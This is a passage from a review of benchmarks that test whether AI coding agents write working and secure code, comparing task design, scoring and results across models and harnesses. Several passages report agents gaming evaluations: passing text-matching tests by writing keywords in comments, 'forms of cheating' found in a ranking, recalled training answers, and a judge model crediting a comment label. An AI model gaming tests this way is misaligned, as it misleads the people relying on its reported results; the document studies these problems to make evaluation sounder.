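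Since language models write both the tests and the solutions, a failed test could mean that either is wrong. AutoBaxBuilder handles this in two phases. First, GPT-5 corrects failing solutions using only the error logs, without seeing the test code, so that it doesn't copy the tests' mistakes into the solutions. Then it judges each test-solution pair against the specification and combines these judgements to decide whether to change the test or the solutions.

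Attacks go through a check like the one in SusVibes, but with no historical fix to compare against. GPT-5 first runs an attack on a trial solution. If the solution is vulnerable, GPT-5 writes a repaired copy. If it is secure, GPT-5 writes a vulnerable copy. It works from a description of the vulnerability, without seeing the attack's code. The attack enters the benchmark only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one.

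To evaluate AutoBaxBuilder, the researchers had it write new tests for the 28 original BaxBench services, then ran these and the experts' tests on the same solutions. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the solutions. Some of the differences came from problems in the experts' work, where the researchers found two incorrect tests and two ambiguous specifications.

The automated attacks marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the experts' attacks did. The researchers inspected all 71 automated attacks by hand to check for false alarms and found only one attack that was unsound. For 11 services, the automated attacks tested the same weakness more thoroughly than the experts' attacks, and for six they covered additional types of weakness. However, among 2,227 working solutions, the automated attacks missed 164 insecure ones that the experts' attacks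 had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

The researchers excluded one category of attack from their main results, those that exhaust a server's resources. In both test sets, the tests for these attacks often penalized a program for not limiting the volume of requests or data when the specification had set no limit.

AutoBaxBuilder then produced 40 new services, called AutoBaxBench, at an average cost of $3.90 each. A person needs about 15 minutes to check one. Published tasks can end up in training data, but the low cost lets researchers replace them regularly. A model might also do better on tests it helped to write, so von Arx and colleagues built a second set of 40 services with entirely different models. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets and showed no systematic advantage on tasks they had helped to create.

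### Memory errors in C and C++

C and C++ leave much of memory management to the programmer, so a missing length check can let a program read or overwrite data it should not touch. Google's OSS-Fuzz service finds such errors by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source programs until one causes a crash. That input is a convenient security test, because anyone can run it on a new version of the program and see whether the program still crashes.

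*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) used these inputs for 318 tasks from 27 projects. In each task, the agent fills a gap in one function. If a fix added only a three-line check, for example, the agent could infer from a gap of exactly those lines that a check belongs there, so the researchers widened such gaps to include neighbouring code unrelated to security. GPT-4o drafted a description of what the missing code does, based on both the vulnerable and the fixed version, and people removed anything specific to security.

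The functional tests come from the project itself. Shen and colleagues checked that these tests ran the function in question by adding a command to the function that prints a message, running the whole test suite, and looking for tests whose output contained the message. Each task needed at least one such test. They also renamed a variable in each function to make memorised answers less useful. Before the change, models sometimes reproduced the developers' code word for word, and afterwards the researchers saw no such copies. However, a model may still have memorised how a fix works and write it with the new variable name.

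Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *SecureVibeBench*, which Zhao and colleagues cite under its earlier name, SecureAgentBench, to test whether agents make the same mistakes as people in the same situation. SusVibes cannot test this because it starts from the version of the code just before the fix. The developer may have introduced the flaw long before then, and the surrounding code may have changed since.

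To recreate the original situation, Chen and colleagues had to find the commit that introduced each flaw, which developers rarely record. They began with 4,993 vulnerabilities and used an algorithm to find the earlier commits that had last changed the lines altered by each fix. This produced candidates for 1,632 vulnerabilities. They then ran the crashing input on three versions of the program. The version just after the candidate commit had to be vulnerable, while the version just before it and the fixed version had to be safe. 254 vulnerabilities met these conditions. After dropping tasks that were too complex, had no usable tests or had other defects, they had 105 tasks from 41 projects.

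The agent receives the project as it was before the mistake, and a description of the change that the developer was about to make. The grader runs the project's tests on the agent's patch and on the developer's, and counts the agent's patch as incorrect if any result differs. It then runs the agent's patched code on the crashing input. Because that input can reveal only the original flaw, the static analyser Semgrep checks the rest of the patch for new ones. Static analysers raise false alarms, so the benchmark labels patches with new warnings "suspicious" instead of vulnerable. A patch counts as correct and secure only if it passes all three checks.

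This design measures how often agents repeat a human mistake. It can't show whether agents or people write more secure code overall, because the researchers chose all 105 tasks from cases where the human developer had failed.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark: a control for tests that match text

Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from CVE-Factory, a collection that comes with ready-made tests. They found that many of its security tests did not run an attack. Some searched the changed file for a keyword or the text of an error message, and others never started the program. An agent could pass such a test by writing the right words in a comment.

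Security experts therefore rewrote all the tests with the help of Qwen3.8-Max, so that each security test attacks the running program from outside. The functional tests must enter the program by the same route as the attacks, so an agent that blocks that route fails them.

The researchers also added a control to catch remaining tests that only match text. They took the vulnerable code and pasted in every line of the fix as a comment. In the archive importer that Kimi K3 got wrong, for instance, this version would still read files with the unsafe call, but `SafeConstructor` would appear in a comment beside it. Comments don't change how the program behaves, so a security test that passes this version must be matching text. The researchers dropped tasks where this happened.

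Each of the 150 vulnerabilities appears in three tasks of different scope. The agent fills in the affected functions (155 missing lines on average), writes the affected files (1,782 lines), or rebuilds a larger part of the project (4,120 lines). The largest scope is the entire project for 68 vulnerabilities, just the files that the fix changed for nine, and a part of up to about 8,000 lines for the rest. Using the same vulnerabilities at all three scopes lets the researchers see how the amount of code affects security without differences between vulnerabilities skewing the comparison.

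One agent drafted the specifications without seeing the fix, so the draft could not reveal it. A second agent, which had seen the fix, rewrote any statement that gave it away or required the vulnerable behaviour. Every statement had to be true of both the vulnerable and the fixed code. Five security experts then checked the results. Before publication, the researchers removed compiled copies of the missing code, stored downloads of the original software, and the commit history, since an agent being tested could have found the answer in any of them.

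Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications and helped write the tests, and it was also one of the six models tested. It finished in the middle of the group, which shows no sign of an advantage, though it could still have had a small one.

### CASE-Bench: refusing everything, and fixing it differently

The second version of A.S.E, which Yu and colleagues call CASE-Bench, tests security with attacks instead of static analysis. It has 145 tasks from 51 projects in seven languages. As in SecRepoBench, the model fills a gap in existing code, and half of the gaps are ten lines or shorter. Experts wrote the functional tests and defined in advance which effect of each attack would count as success, such as a memory error or an action the attacker had no permission to perform.

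Yu and colleagues confirmed that each vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed to stop the attack, and that each fixed version passed the tests and stopped the attack. They then tried two more kinds of solution, including "deny-all" code, which refuses every request and should therefore fail the functional tests. It initially passed in six of the 145 tasks, so the researchers strengthened those tests until it failed in every task.

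The other was an alternative secure solution, which a reviewer wrote before seeing the official fix. The benchmark accepted it in 143 of the 145 tasks. This is direct evidence that most of the tasks don't have the overly strict tests that OpenAI often found in SWE-bench Verified. One alternative per task can't prove that the tests accept every secure solution, but it is a more direct check than the experts' judgement that SusVibes relied on.

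CASE-Bench also records where each task's security requirements can be found in the project. One task, from the image library libjpeg-turbo, asks for code that reads the width and height of a GIF. The request does not mention that the width can be zero, which would make the program divide by zero. The project's readers for other image formats already reject zero, and the experts marked those checks as relevant safeguards. These labels let researchers tell whether a model had seen a safeguard before it wrote insecure code.

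### How they compare with issue-resolution benchmarks

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the agent is told | Hidden tests | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench and Verified | Pull requests that resolved issues | The issue | Developers' tests from the pull request, old and new | The tested behaviour works |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to public and private projects | A rewritten issue with detailed requirements | Developers' tests | The tested requirements work |
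| SusVibes | Commits that fixed vulnerabilities | A feature request and, in the main runs, a general security reminder | Developers' functional tests, and revised tests from the fix | The feature works without the old flaw |
| BaxBench | Services designed by experts | A specification of the service | Experts' functional tests and attacks | The service works and the attacks fail |
| AutoBaxBench | Services designed by a language model | A specification of the service | Functional tests and attacks written by the model | The service works and the attacks fail |
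| SecRepoBench | OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities | A neutral description of the code missing from a function | Developers' tests and a crashing input | The tests pass and the program does not crash |
| SecureVibeBench | Commits that introduced OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities | A description of the original change | Developers' tests, a crashing input and a static analyser | The patch matches the developer's test results, does not crash and raises no new warning |
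| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Public CVEs and flaws from the experts' own companies | A functional specification | Rewritten functional tests and attacks | The code works and the attacks fail |
| CASE-Bench | CVEs with a working attack | A functional requirement and selected project code | Experts' functional tests and an attack | The code works and the attack has no effect |

In the last column, a pass for the security benchmarks means success on both kinds of test, and the share of such passes is the joint pass rate. The papers use different names for this rate. It is called "SecPass" in SusVibes, but Wu and colleagues call it "Func∧Sec" and use "SecPass" for security alone. The joint rate is "sec_pass@1" in AutoBaxBench and "secure-pass@1" in SecRepoBench, where "secure %" is security alone. Confusing the joint rate with security alone can change a result considerably. The best agent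 that Shen and colleagues tested has a joint rate of 53.5% and a rate of 67.9% for security alone.

The two families of benchmark also treat unstated requirements in opposite ways. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it counted tests of behaviour missing from the task description as faulty. Security benchmarks test such behaviour on purpose, because users rarely list the attacks that their software should resist. This is reasonable if a competent programmer could work out the security requirements from the request and the project. Yu and colleagues had experts check this for each task in CASE-Bench. In 38 tasks, the request and the file being edited were enough. In 99, the programmer would also need to read the relevant safeguards and related code elsewhere in the project. In the remaining eight, the programmer could not work out the requirement from either the request or the project,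 so an agent could meet it only through general caution or luck.

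## How large is the gap between working code and secure code?

On tasks where human programmers once introduced a vulnerability, the best agents of autumn 2026 produce working code almost nine times out of ten, but only a little over 40% of that working code is secure. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model of 2025, the secure share was about 20%. These figures vary a great deal with the benchmark, the instructions and the harness.

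### The first results for agents

Zhao and colleagues ran four models on SusVibes in each of three harnesses. Besides SWE-agent and Claude Code, they used OpenHands, an open-source harness. Each cell gives the functional pass rate, then the joint pass rate:

| Functional / joint, in % | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
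| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

The joint rate averaged 8.4% over the twelve pairings and never exceeded 12.9%. Skill at writing working code did not predict security. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the fewest tasks, but on the tasks that all four models completed, 30.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed at least twice as many tasks in every harness, but only 21.4% of its solutions to the shared tasks were secure. These percentages are rough because the shared set contains at most 37 tasks, the most that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in any harness.

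Two benchmarks of C and C++ code gave higher rates of code that was both correct and secure. The best rates were 23.8% on Chen and colleagues' SecureVibeBench and 53.5% on Shen and colleagues' SecRepoBench, which requires only part of one function to be written.

### Six agents without a security reminder

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, released by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, tested newer models with instructions that did not mention security. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other five models ran in Claude Code, all at their highest reasoning setting and without network access. The last column counts a vulnerability only if the agent wrote working and secure code at all three scopes, from filling in functions to rebuilding a large part of the project.

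| Score in % | Functional | Joint | Conditional | Secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Again, the functional rate is a poor predictor of security. Kimi K3 completed the most tasks, but the smallest share of its working solutions were secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than the rest, yet its working solutions were secure about as often as those of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. On the 271 tasks that all six models completed, Kimi K3 secured 17.3% and the others between 24.7% and 27.7%, so easier tasks do not explain the pattern.

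The models did not all secure the same tasks. Claude Fable 5 secured 113 and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 111, but they had only 62 in common. All six models secured only 19 of the 450 tasks, at least one secured 198 (44%), and none secured the remaining 252. So on many tasks where one model wrote insecure code, another wrote a secure solution.

A single model's results also varied by scope. Claude Fable 5 avoided 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities at all three scopes, 39 at one or two, and 93 at none. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have avoided fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities at all three scopes. If it had always avoided some vulnerabilities and never avoided the rest, the figure would have been close to its joint rate of 25%. The actual figure of 12% lies between the two, so the model does much better on some vulnerabilities than on others, but one secure solution is weak evidence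 that it will avoid the same vulnerability at another scope.

Writing more code lowered the functional rate but not the conditional security rate. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from filling in functions to rebuilding large parts of projects, its functional rate fell from 94.0% to 84.7% and its joint rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, although Wu and colleagues describe the joint rate as flat or rising as scope grows for every model. Its conditional rate hardly changed (27% and 26%), and the other five models' conditional rates all rose.

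### The Agent Security League in 2026

Tracking the trend requires scores for successive models on the same tasks. Endor Labs, which sells code-security products, has published such scores since April 2026 in a ranking called the Agent Security League. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) introduced the League as an extension of SusVibes to commercial agents. The League uses an earlier edition of the benchmark, with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. Agents get one attempt per task and are told to follow security best practices, but not that the code has a history of vulnerabilities.

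Endor Labs has an interest in showing that agents write insecure code. The League's page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, advertises a product that supplies the "security context" agents supposedly lack. But the tasks and tests come from academic researchers, and Endor Labs first repeated four of their experiments, with similar results. The largest difference was for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 55.0% functional and 7.5% joint in Endor Labs' run, compared with 61.0% and 10.5% in the original.

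Endor Labs leaves a few tasks out of the score because their security tests demand details that an agent could hardly guess. The published percentages fit a total of 179 remaining tasks. It also gives no credit for solutions that it judges a model to have copied or recalled from training. This table lists nine Claude models that it tested in Claude Code from February to September, in order of testing:

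| Score in % | Functional | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.8 | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 43.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 42.9 |

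Until March, the models improved almost only at writing working code. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the functional rate rose by 33 points and the conditional rate did not change. This supported Compagna's statement in April that agents "are not getting better at writing safe code". By September, that was no longer true. The best joint rate in any harness rose from 17.3% at the launch to 24.0% with GPT-5.5 in Endor Labs' June ranking, about 29% with Claude Fable 5 later that month, and 37.4% with Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

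*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes three tasks that only Claude Fable 5.1 has secured. One comes from Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The original code stored a list's new length before copying the data into the list. When a program built a list from its own elements, the safety checks used the new length during the copying, so they did not stop the program from reading and writing beyond the list. The developers fixed this by copying the data before storing the length. Claude Fable 5.1 put the steps in the same order, rewriting four of the compiler's functions. It took about 24 minutes and used its tools 153 times, compared with its average of 42 per task.

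OpenAI's models improved similarly. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a functional rate of 82.1% and a joint rate of 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. GPT-6 Astra reached the one-hour limit on 29 tasks. Codex submits whatever has been written by then, and 12 of those unfinished attempts passed both kinds of test.

The latest result shows no further gain in security. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published by Endor Labs on 16 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1 on joint pass rate. Fable 5.2 took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, down from 7.2, and cost 72% less. Its functional rate fell, but Endor Labs removed 63 solutions that it judged the model had recalled from training, so the fall does not mean the model had become worse at programming.

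### Two in five working solutions are secure

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, works out the conditional rate for the September results. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 solutions that passed the functional tests, and 67 of them also passed the security tests:

67 / 156 = 42.9%

The other 89 solutions, or 57%, worked but still had the old vulnerability. For GPT-6 Astra the conditional rate was 41.5%. The rates for the two models' predecessors were 29.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.4% for Claude Fable 5, and Haynes concludes that the rate rose from roughly 30% to 42% within one generation.

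The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Endor Labs removed no solutions by GPT-6 Astra and only one by GPT-5.6 Sol, but it removed many by Claude Fable 5. Counting the recalled solutions would shrink the Claude models' rise to three points, from 41% to 44%. Claude Opus 5 had also reached 43.9% already, so Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over it in joint rate came entirely from completing more tasks.

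For the OpenAI pair, most of the gain in the joint rate came from a larger share of working solutions being secure. The joint rate grew by a factor of 34.1 / 20.1, or 1.70. The functional rate grew by a factor of 1.21 and the conditional rate by 1.40, and 1.21 × 1.40 is about 1.70.

With only 179 tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. A score near 37% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so Claude Fable 5.1's six-task lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. The 14-point rise in joint rate between the two OpenAI models is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in their conditional rate is about two standard errors, so its size is less certain. The rise from 12–18% for the Claude models of early 2026 to more than 40% is far too large to be noise.

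Haynes also suggests that the close agreement between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reflects a property of the problem more than a weakness in either model. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two numbers, each uncertain by about four points. Models with similar rates also need not run into the same obstacle. The two leading models in Wu and colleagues' results had nearly identical conditional rates, but each secured barely more than half of the tasks that the other secured.

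Even a real rise in the share of working solutions that are secure may not reduce the number of vulnerabilities that users accept. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 121 of the 179 tasks, 36 of them securely, which left 85 working but vulnerable solutions. GPT-6 Astra completed 147, 61 of them securely, which left 86. A user who accepted everything that passed the functional tests would have had one more vulnerable solution from the newer model, but also 25 more secure ones, because it completed 26 more tasks.

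The 57% is an estimate of how often working code is vulnerable when the request has already led a programmer to write vulnerable code. As with SusVibes, none of these rates applies to programming in general.

### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness can affect scores almost as much as changing the model. In June, Compagna (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 59.8% on functional correctness and 19.0% on correctness and security jointly. A week later, Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reported 72.6% and 29% for the same model in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The conditional rate rose from 32% to 40%, almost as large a difference as the gain from the next model.

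Part of that difference has little to do with how well the model wrote code. The run in Claude Code had frequent timeouts, and Endor Labs removed many of its solutions as copied or recalled. The harness affects the score because it determines how long an agent can work and whether it can look up the original fix.

GPT-5.5 completed 84.9% of the tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure was similar, at 24.0% and 22.4%. Its working code was therefore secure more often in Codex (36%) than in Cursor (28%). Endor Labs concluded from this comparison that the harness matters as much as the model's capability.

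Other pairs in the ranking do not support that general rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had a joint rate of 11.2% in Cursor and 10.6% in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.7 had rates of 18.4% and 16.8%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the best harness depended on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet completed more tasks in SWE-agent than in Claude Code, while Kimi K2 completed almost twice as many in Claude Code as in SWE-agent. On the tasks completed in all three harnesses, the share of secure solutions ranged only from 17.4% in Claude Code to 23.3% in SWE-agent. The harness matters, but its effect varies and is sometimes small, and no harness is the most secure for every model.

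### Veracode's nearly flat pass rate

Veracode, which sells code-security products, gives many models short coding tasks and uses static analysis to check the resulting code for vulnerabilities. The average pass rate has risen only from 55% to 56%. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October that Claude and GPT-6 models led the company's latest ranking and that overall progress was slow.

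Veracode's 56% is higher than any joint rate of correctness and security in the League, but its models didn't necessarily write safer code, because the 56% measures security alone on small tasks. The difference in trend is more interesting, and the two sets of results could both be right.

One reason is the size of the tasks. Another of the three tasks that only Claude Fable 5.1 secured comes from Home Assistant, a program that controls devices in the home. The original code served the program's error log, which could contain sensitive data, as a static file, so anyone on the network could read it. According to Compagna, Claude Fable 5.1 read the project's login and file-serving code and noticed that static files bypass the login check. It then served the log through a page that requires a login. A short task with no surrounding project gives an agent no chance to notice such things, so it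 can't measure whether models have become better at noticing them.

Static analysis can also hide part of an improvement. Suppose a share s of the solutions is truly secure, and the analyser passes a share a of the secure solutions and a share b of the insecure ones. The measured pass rate is then

a × s + b × (1 − s) = b + (a − b) × s

A perfect analyser would report the true share of code that is secure. If an analyser wrongly flags 20% of secure samples and passes 40% of insecure ones, a true rise of 12 percentage points in that share appears as a rise of 4.8. These error rates are illustrative, since nobody has published the rates for Veracode's analyser on this code. But any analyser that makes both kinds of error will understate changes in security and misreport its level.

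Finally, the 56% is an average over many models. If it still includes small or older models, the few best ones can improve without changing it much. The League's largest gains came from a handful of new models in 2026.

A less favourable explanation is that agents may have become better at exploring projects and testing their work, while the code a model writes in one go is no safer than before. The League would then measure a real improvement, but people who ask a chatbot for a single function would not benefit from it. Running the League's models on Veracode's tasks, and Veracode's analyser on the League's patches, would help separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the grading.

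### Why the scores cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results or to arrange them by date into one curve. GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that would be a mistake, since three experiments tested it in the same harness, Codex:

| Experiment | Security reminder | Joint rate in % |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security League | Yes | 20.1 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, main run | No | 24.7 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, extra run | Yes | 46.2 |

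The last two rows differ because Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code, which nearly doubled the joint rate. The first and third rows both include a reminder, yet one score is less than half the other. The tasks and the details of the instructions differ. League tasks are feature requests for Python projects, while Wu and colleagues provide long specifications in seven languages. Endor Labs also removes solutions it considers recalled, and Wu and colleagues do not. Treating the League's September scores as a continuation of the October benchmark's main results would mean comparing agents that received a reminder with agents that did not.

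Agents can score far higher on ordinary tasks than on tasks based on historical mistakes. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same web application, with features such as logins, file uploads and search. They left the security defaults open and ran 33 attacks on the finished code. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of these tests with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and 73% to 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to protections that FastAPI provides automatically.

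In the League, the same two pairings of model and harness have joint rates of 10.6% and 21.8%. The tasks are different, and so is the scoring. Ong and Vikati count the share of attacks that an application withstands, whereas the League gives no credit for a task if the code fails any test. An application that withstood 31 of the 33 attacks would score 94% under Ong and Vikati's method and zero under the League's.

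The data also change after publication. Zhao and colleagues first reported 61.0% functional and 10.5% joint for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on 200 tasks, and now report 57.0% and 11.8% on the revised set of 186. The League's figures for that pairing, on the older tasks, are 55.3% and 7.8%. Compagna (2026) announced a re-evaluation of the League in June, after finding grading errors and forms of cheating that earlier checks had missed. GPT-5.4's joint rate in Codex rose from 17.3% in April to 21.8% in the June ranking, although the run date had not changed. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported 70.9% functional and 23.5% joint for that pairing in July, but by September Endor Labs had lowered these to 67.6% and 20.1%.

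The revision increases the difference between the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 10.6 to 14.0 points. It also puts GPT-5.6 Sol below the June scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which Endor Labs may have calculated under different rules. Claude Fable 5.1 also has two published joint rates, 37.4% and 36.9%, which differ by one task in 179.

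## How far can the security scores be trusted?

A security score depends on which tasks the researchers chose, how they decided whether code was secure, and whether the agent had already seen the answer. Problems with any of these can make agents look safer or less safe than they are. Some are large enough to change a ranking, but none is large enough to eliminate the gap between how often agents write working code and how often they write secure code.

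### Tasks chosen because a programmer made a mistake

SusVibes, SecureVibeBench, CASE-Bench and the Last Secure Code Benchmark all start from vulnerabilities that people once wrote. This makes agents look less safe than they are on everyday work, because most programming requests do not invite a known mistake. Suppose that 5% of an agent's tasks resemble those in a benchmark and that 70% of its working solutions to them are vulnerable. Suppose also that 2% of its solutions to all other tasks are vulnerable. The overall share of vulnerable code is then

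0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.054, or 5.4%

These numbers are illustrative. A benchmark can supply only the 70%, and the overall share depends just as much on the other two figures.

If a model's joint rate is 25%, the other 75% of its solutions include code that did not work as well as code that worked but failed the security tests. Of Claude Fable 5's 450 attempts in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, 113 (25%) worked and were secure, 297 (66%) worked but failed the security tests, and 40 (9%) did not work.

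Wu and colleagues also preferred difficult cases. They scored each public CVE by the number of files and lines that the fix changed and by the size of the project, and took the highest-scoring ones in each language first. Yu and colleagues' selection for CASE-Bench instead favoured flaws that are confined to one place and easy to reproduce. They kept only 144 of 1,236 vulnerabilities, excluding fixes that changed more than ten files and rejecting many other candidates because the old software would not build, the attack did not work, or the flawed code was not in one coherent place.

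The scores also depend on the mix of weaknesses in the benchmark. Across the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, the joint rate was 34% for memory errors but 2% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something it should not. The same agents would have scored higher if the benchmark had included more memory errors.

The scores also can't be used to compare AI agents with human programmers, because the way tasks were selected guarantees that the original human version scores 0%. Claude Fable 5's 25% therefore does not show that it writes safer code than people do. If one programmer in ten would make a mistake, the benchmark includes the project where it happened, even though the other nine would have passed. A fair comparison would need new programmers to attempt the same requests. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report such an experiment.

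### Scanners, attacks and judges

Static analysis and exploit tests often produce opposite results on the same code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, argues that a static analysis label reflects what the checker detects, and the checker may miss a path that an attacker could use, while an exploit test measures the code itself.

Yu and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They took 28,984 working solutions by six models and checked each one twice, with the task's exploit and with rules for its type of weakness in CodeQL and a similar tool called Joern:

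| | Exploit fails | Exploit succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 | 13,916 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 | 15,068 |
| Total | 7,039 | 21,945 | 28,984 |

The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of the solutions. Some of their agreement is due to chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. It is 0 when two methods agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here they agreed on 63.2% of the solutions, and chance alone would have produced 51.0%:

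κ = (0.632 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.25

Overall, static analysis made the models look about twice as safe as the exploit tests did. It flagged nothing in 48% of the solutions, but only 24% resisted the exploit. It missed 40% of the exploited solutions, including some with an off-by-one bounds check. It also flagged 27% of the solutions that resisted the exploit, and these alarms could be false or point to flaws that the exploit did not reach.

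The same rules missed only 17% of the vulnerable versions of the projects' original code. Models may more often write code that looks like a defence but does not work. Yu and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluating with static analysis alone would have favoured code that merely contains defensive patterns.

These results also show how static analysis can understate progress. If the exploit verdicts are correct, the analysers passed 73% of the secure solutions and 40% of the insecure ones. At those rates, a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of secure code would raise the pass rate by only 4 points. Veracode uses a different analyser, so the effect on its nearly flat pass rate could be larger or smaller.

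Exploits can also make code look safer than it is, because code that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the original exploit, for example with the harmful input encoded differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the solutions that had resisted the original. If this held for every task, the share of working solutions that are secure would fall from 24.3% to about 22.5%.

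The correction is much larger when the original attacks were less thorough, as in von Arx and colleagues' comparison of automated and expert attacks. It is hard to know when a set of attacks is complete. People who reviewed a sample of the automated attacks often disagreed about whether those attacks covered enough.

Some benchmarks use a language model as the oracle. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of mostly short programs and explains why a program's output may not be enough to judge it. In one example, a secure and a vulnerable program both return nothing and exit normally when given a forbidden file path, but the vulnerable one has already opened the file. An exploit test can detect this difference only if it includes monitoring designed for that flaw. A language model can judge many kinds of behaviour without such monitoring, but its judgement may be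 wrong.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) examined the DualGauge judge's verdicts on 59 tasks. In two tasks the code had not run, yet the judge read it and passed every security test. In two other verdicts, the judge gave a label in a code comment as its reason for a pass. These errors make code look safer than it is. The judge also erred in the other direction by failing to reach a verdict on 14 security tests, which the benchmark counts as failures. Twelve of these were in a single task where the program had correctly blocked the attack.

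### Faulty tests

Farinha's paper, published in October 2026, criticises the tests in both DualGauge and BaxBench. He gave agents security requirements from a manual he had written, and their code became stricter in ways that the functional tests did not allow for. For instance, one BaxBench test creates an account with the password `pass1`. The task sets no minimum length, but an application that requires eight characters fails. Other applications failed because they would not start when given an 11-character secret key or because they rejected card numbers with an invalid check digit. Such failures make agents look worse at security as well as function, because a solution that fails the functional tests earns no joint credit for function and security.

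Farinha reran the tests with passwords, keys and card numbers that follow published standards. In one web framework, the agent with the requirements went from 16 to 20 working and secure applications out of 28, while the agent without them stayed at 17. This is weak evidence, because Farinha was testing his own tool, made one attempt per task and chose the new values after seeing the results. It is also debatable whether functional tests that conflict with secure code are wrong. He identified seven DualGauge tasks with such a conflict, but could cite a published standard in favour of the stricter code in only one.

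Other faults make agents look safer. In two of BaxBench's 28 scenarios, the security tests end without a result by design, so they can never confirm that an application is secure. BaxBench counts a working application as secure if no attack succeeds, so a missing result can count in the agent's favour. In one of Farinha's runs with the standard prompt, only 23 of the 28 applications completed all their security tests, and attacks succeeded against nine of those. At most 14 applications therefore resisted a full set of attacks, but 17 were credited in the run's joint score, so at least three received credit without a complete security check.

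The Agent Security League still uses an older edition of SusVibes, in which some security tests could reject secure alternatives. Experts have since revised those tests. The League leaves out some of the affected tasks, but its scores may be slightly too low.

A badly designed test can pass insecure code and fail secure code. Wu and colleagues found that a file-deletion test in SALLM, an older benchmark, looks for an expected error message but never checks whether the protected file still exists. A program could pass by printing the message even if it deleted the file, and a program that protected the file could fail because it worded the message differently.

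Validating the tests on alternative solutions and having people review them reduce these errors, but *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that these checks do not eliminate them. CASE-Bench went through such checks, and a manual audit confirmed 95.7% of its verdicts, so faulty tests probably shift its scores by only a few points.

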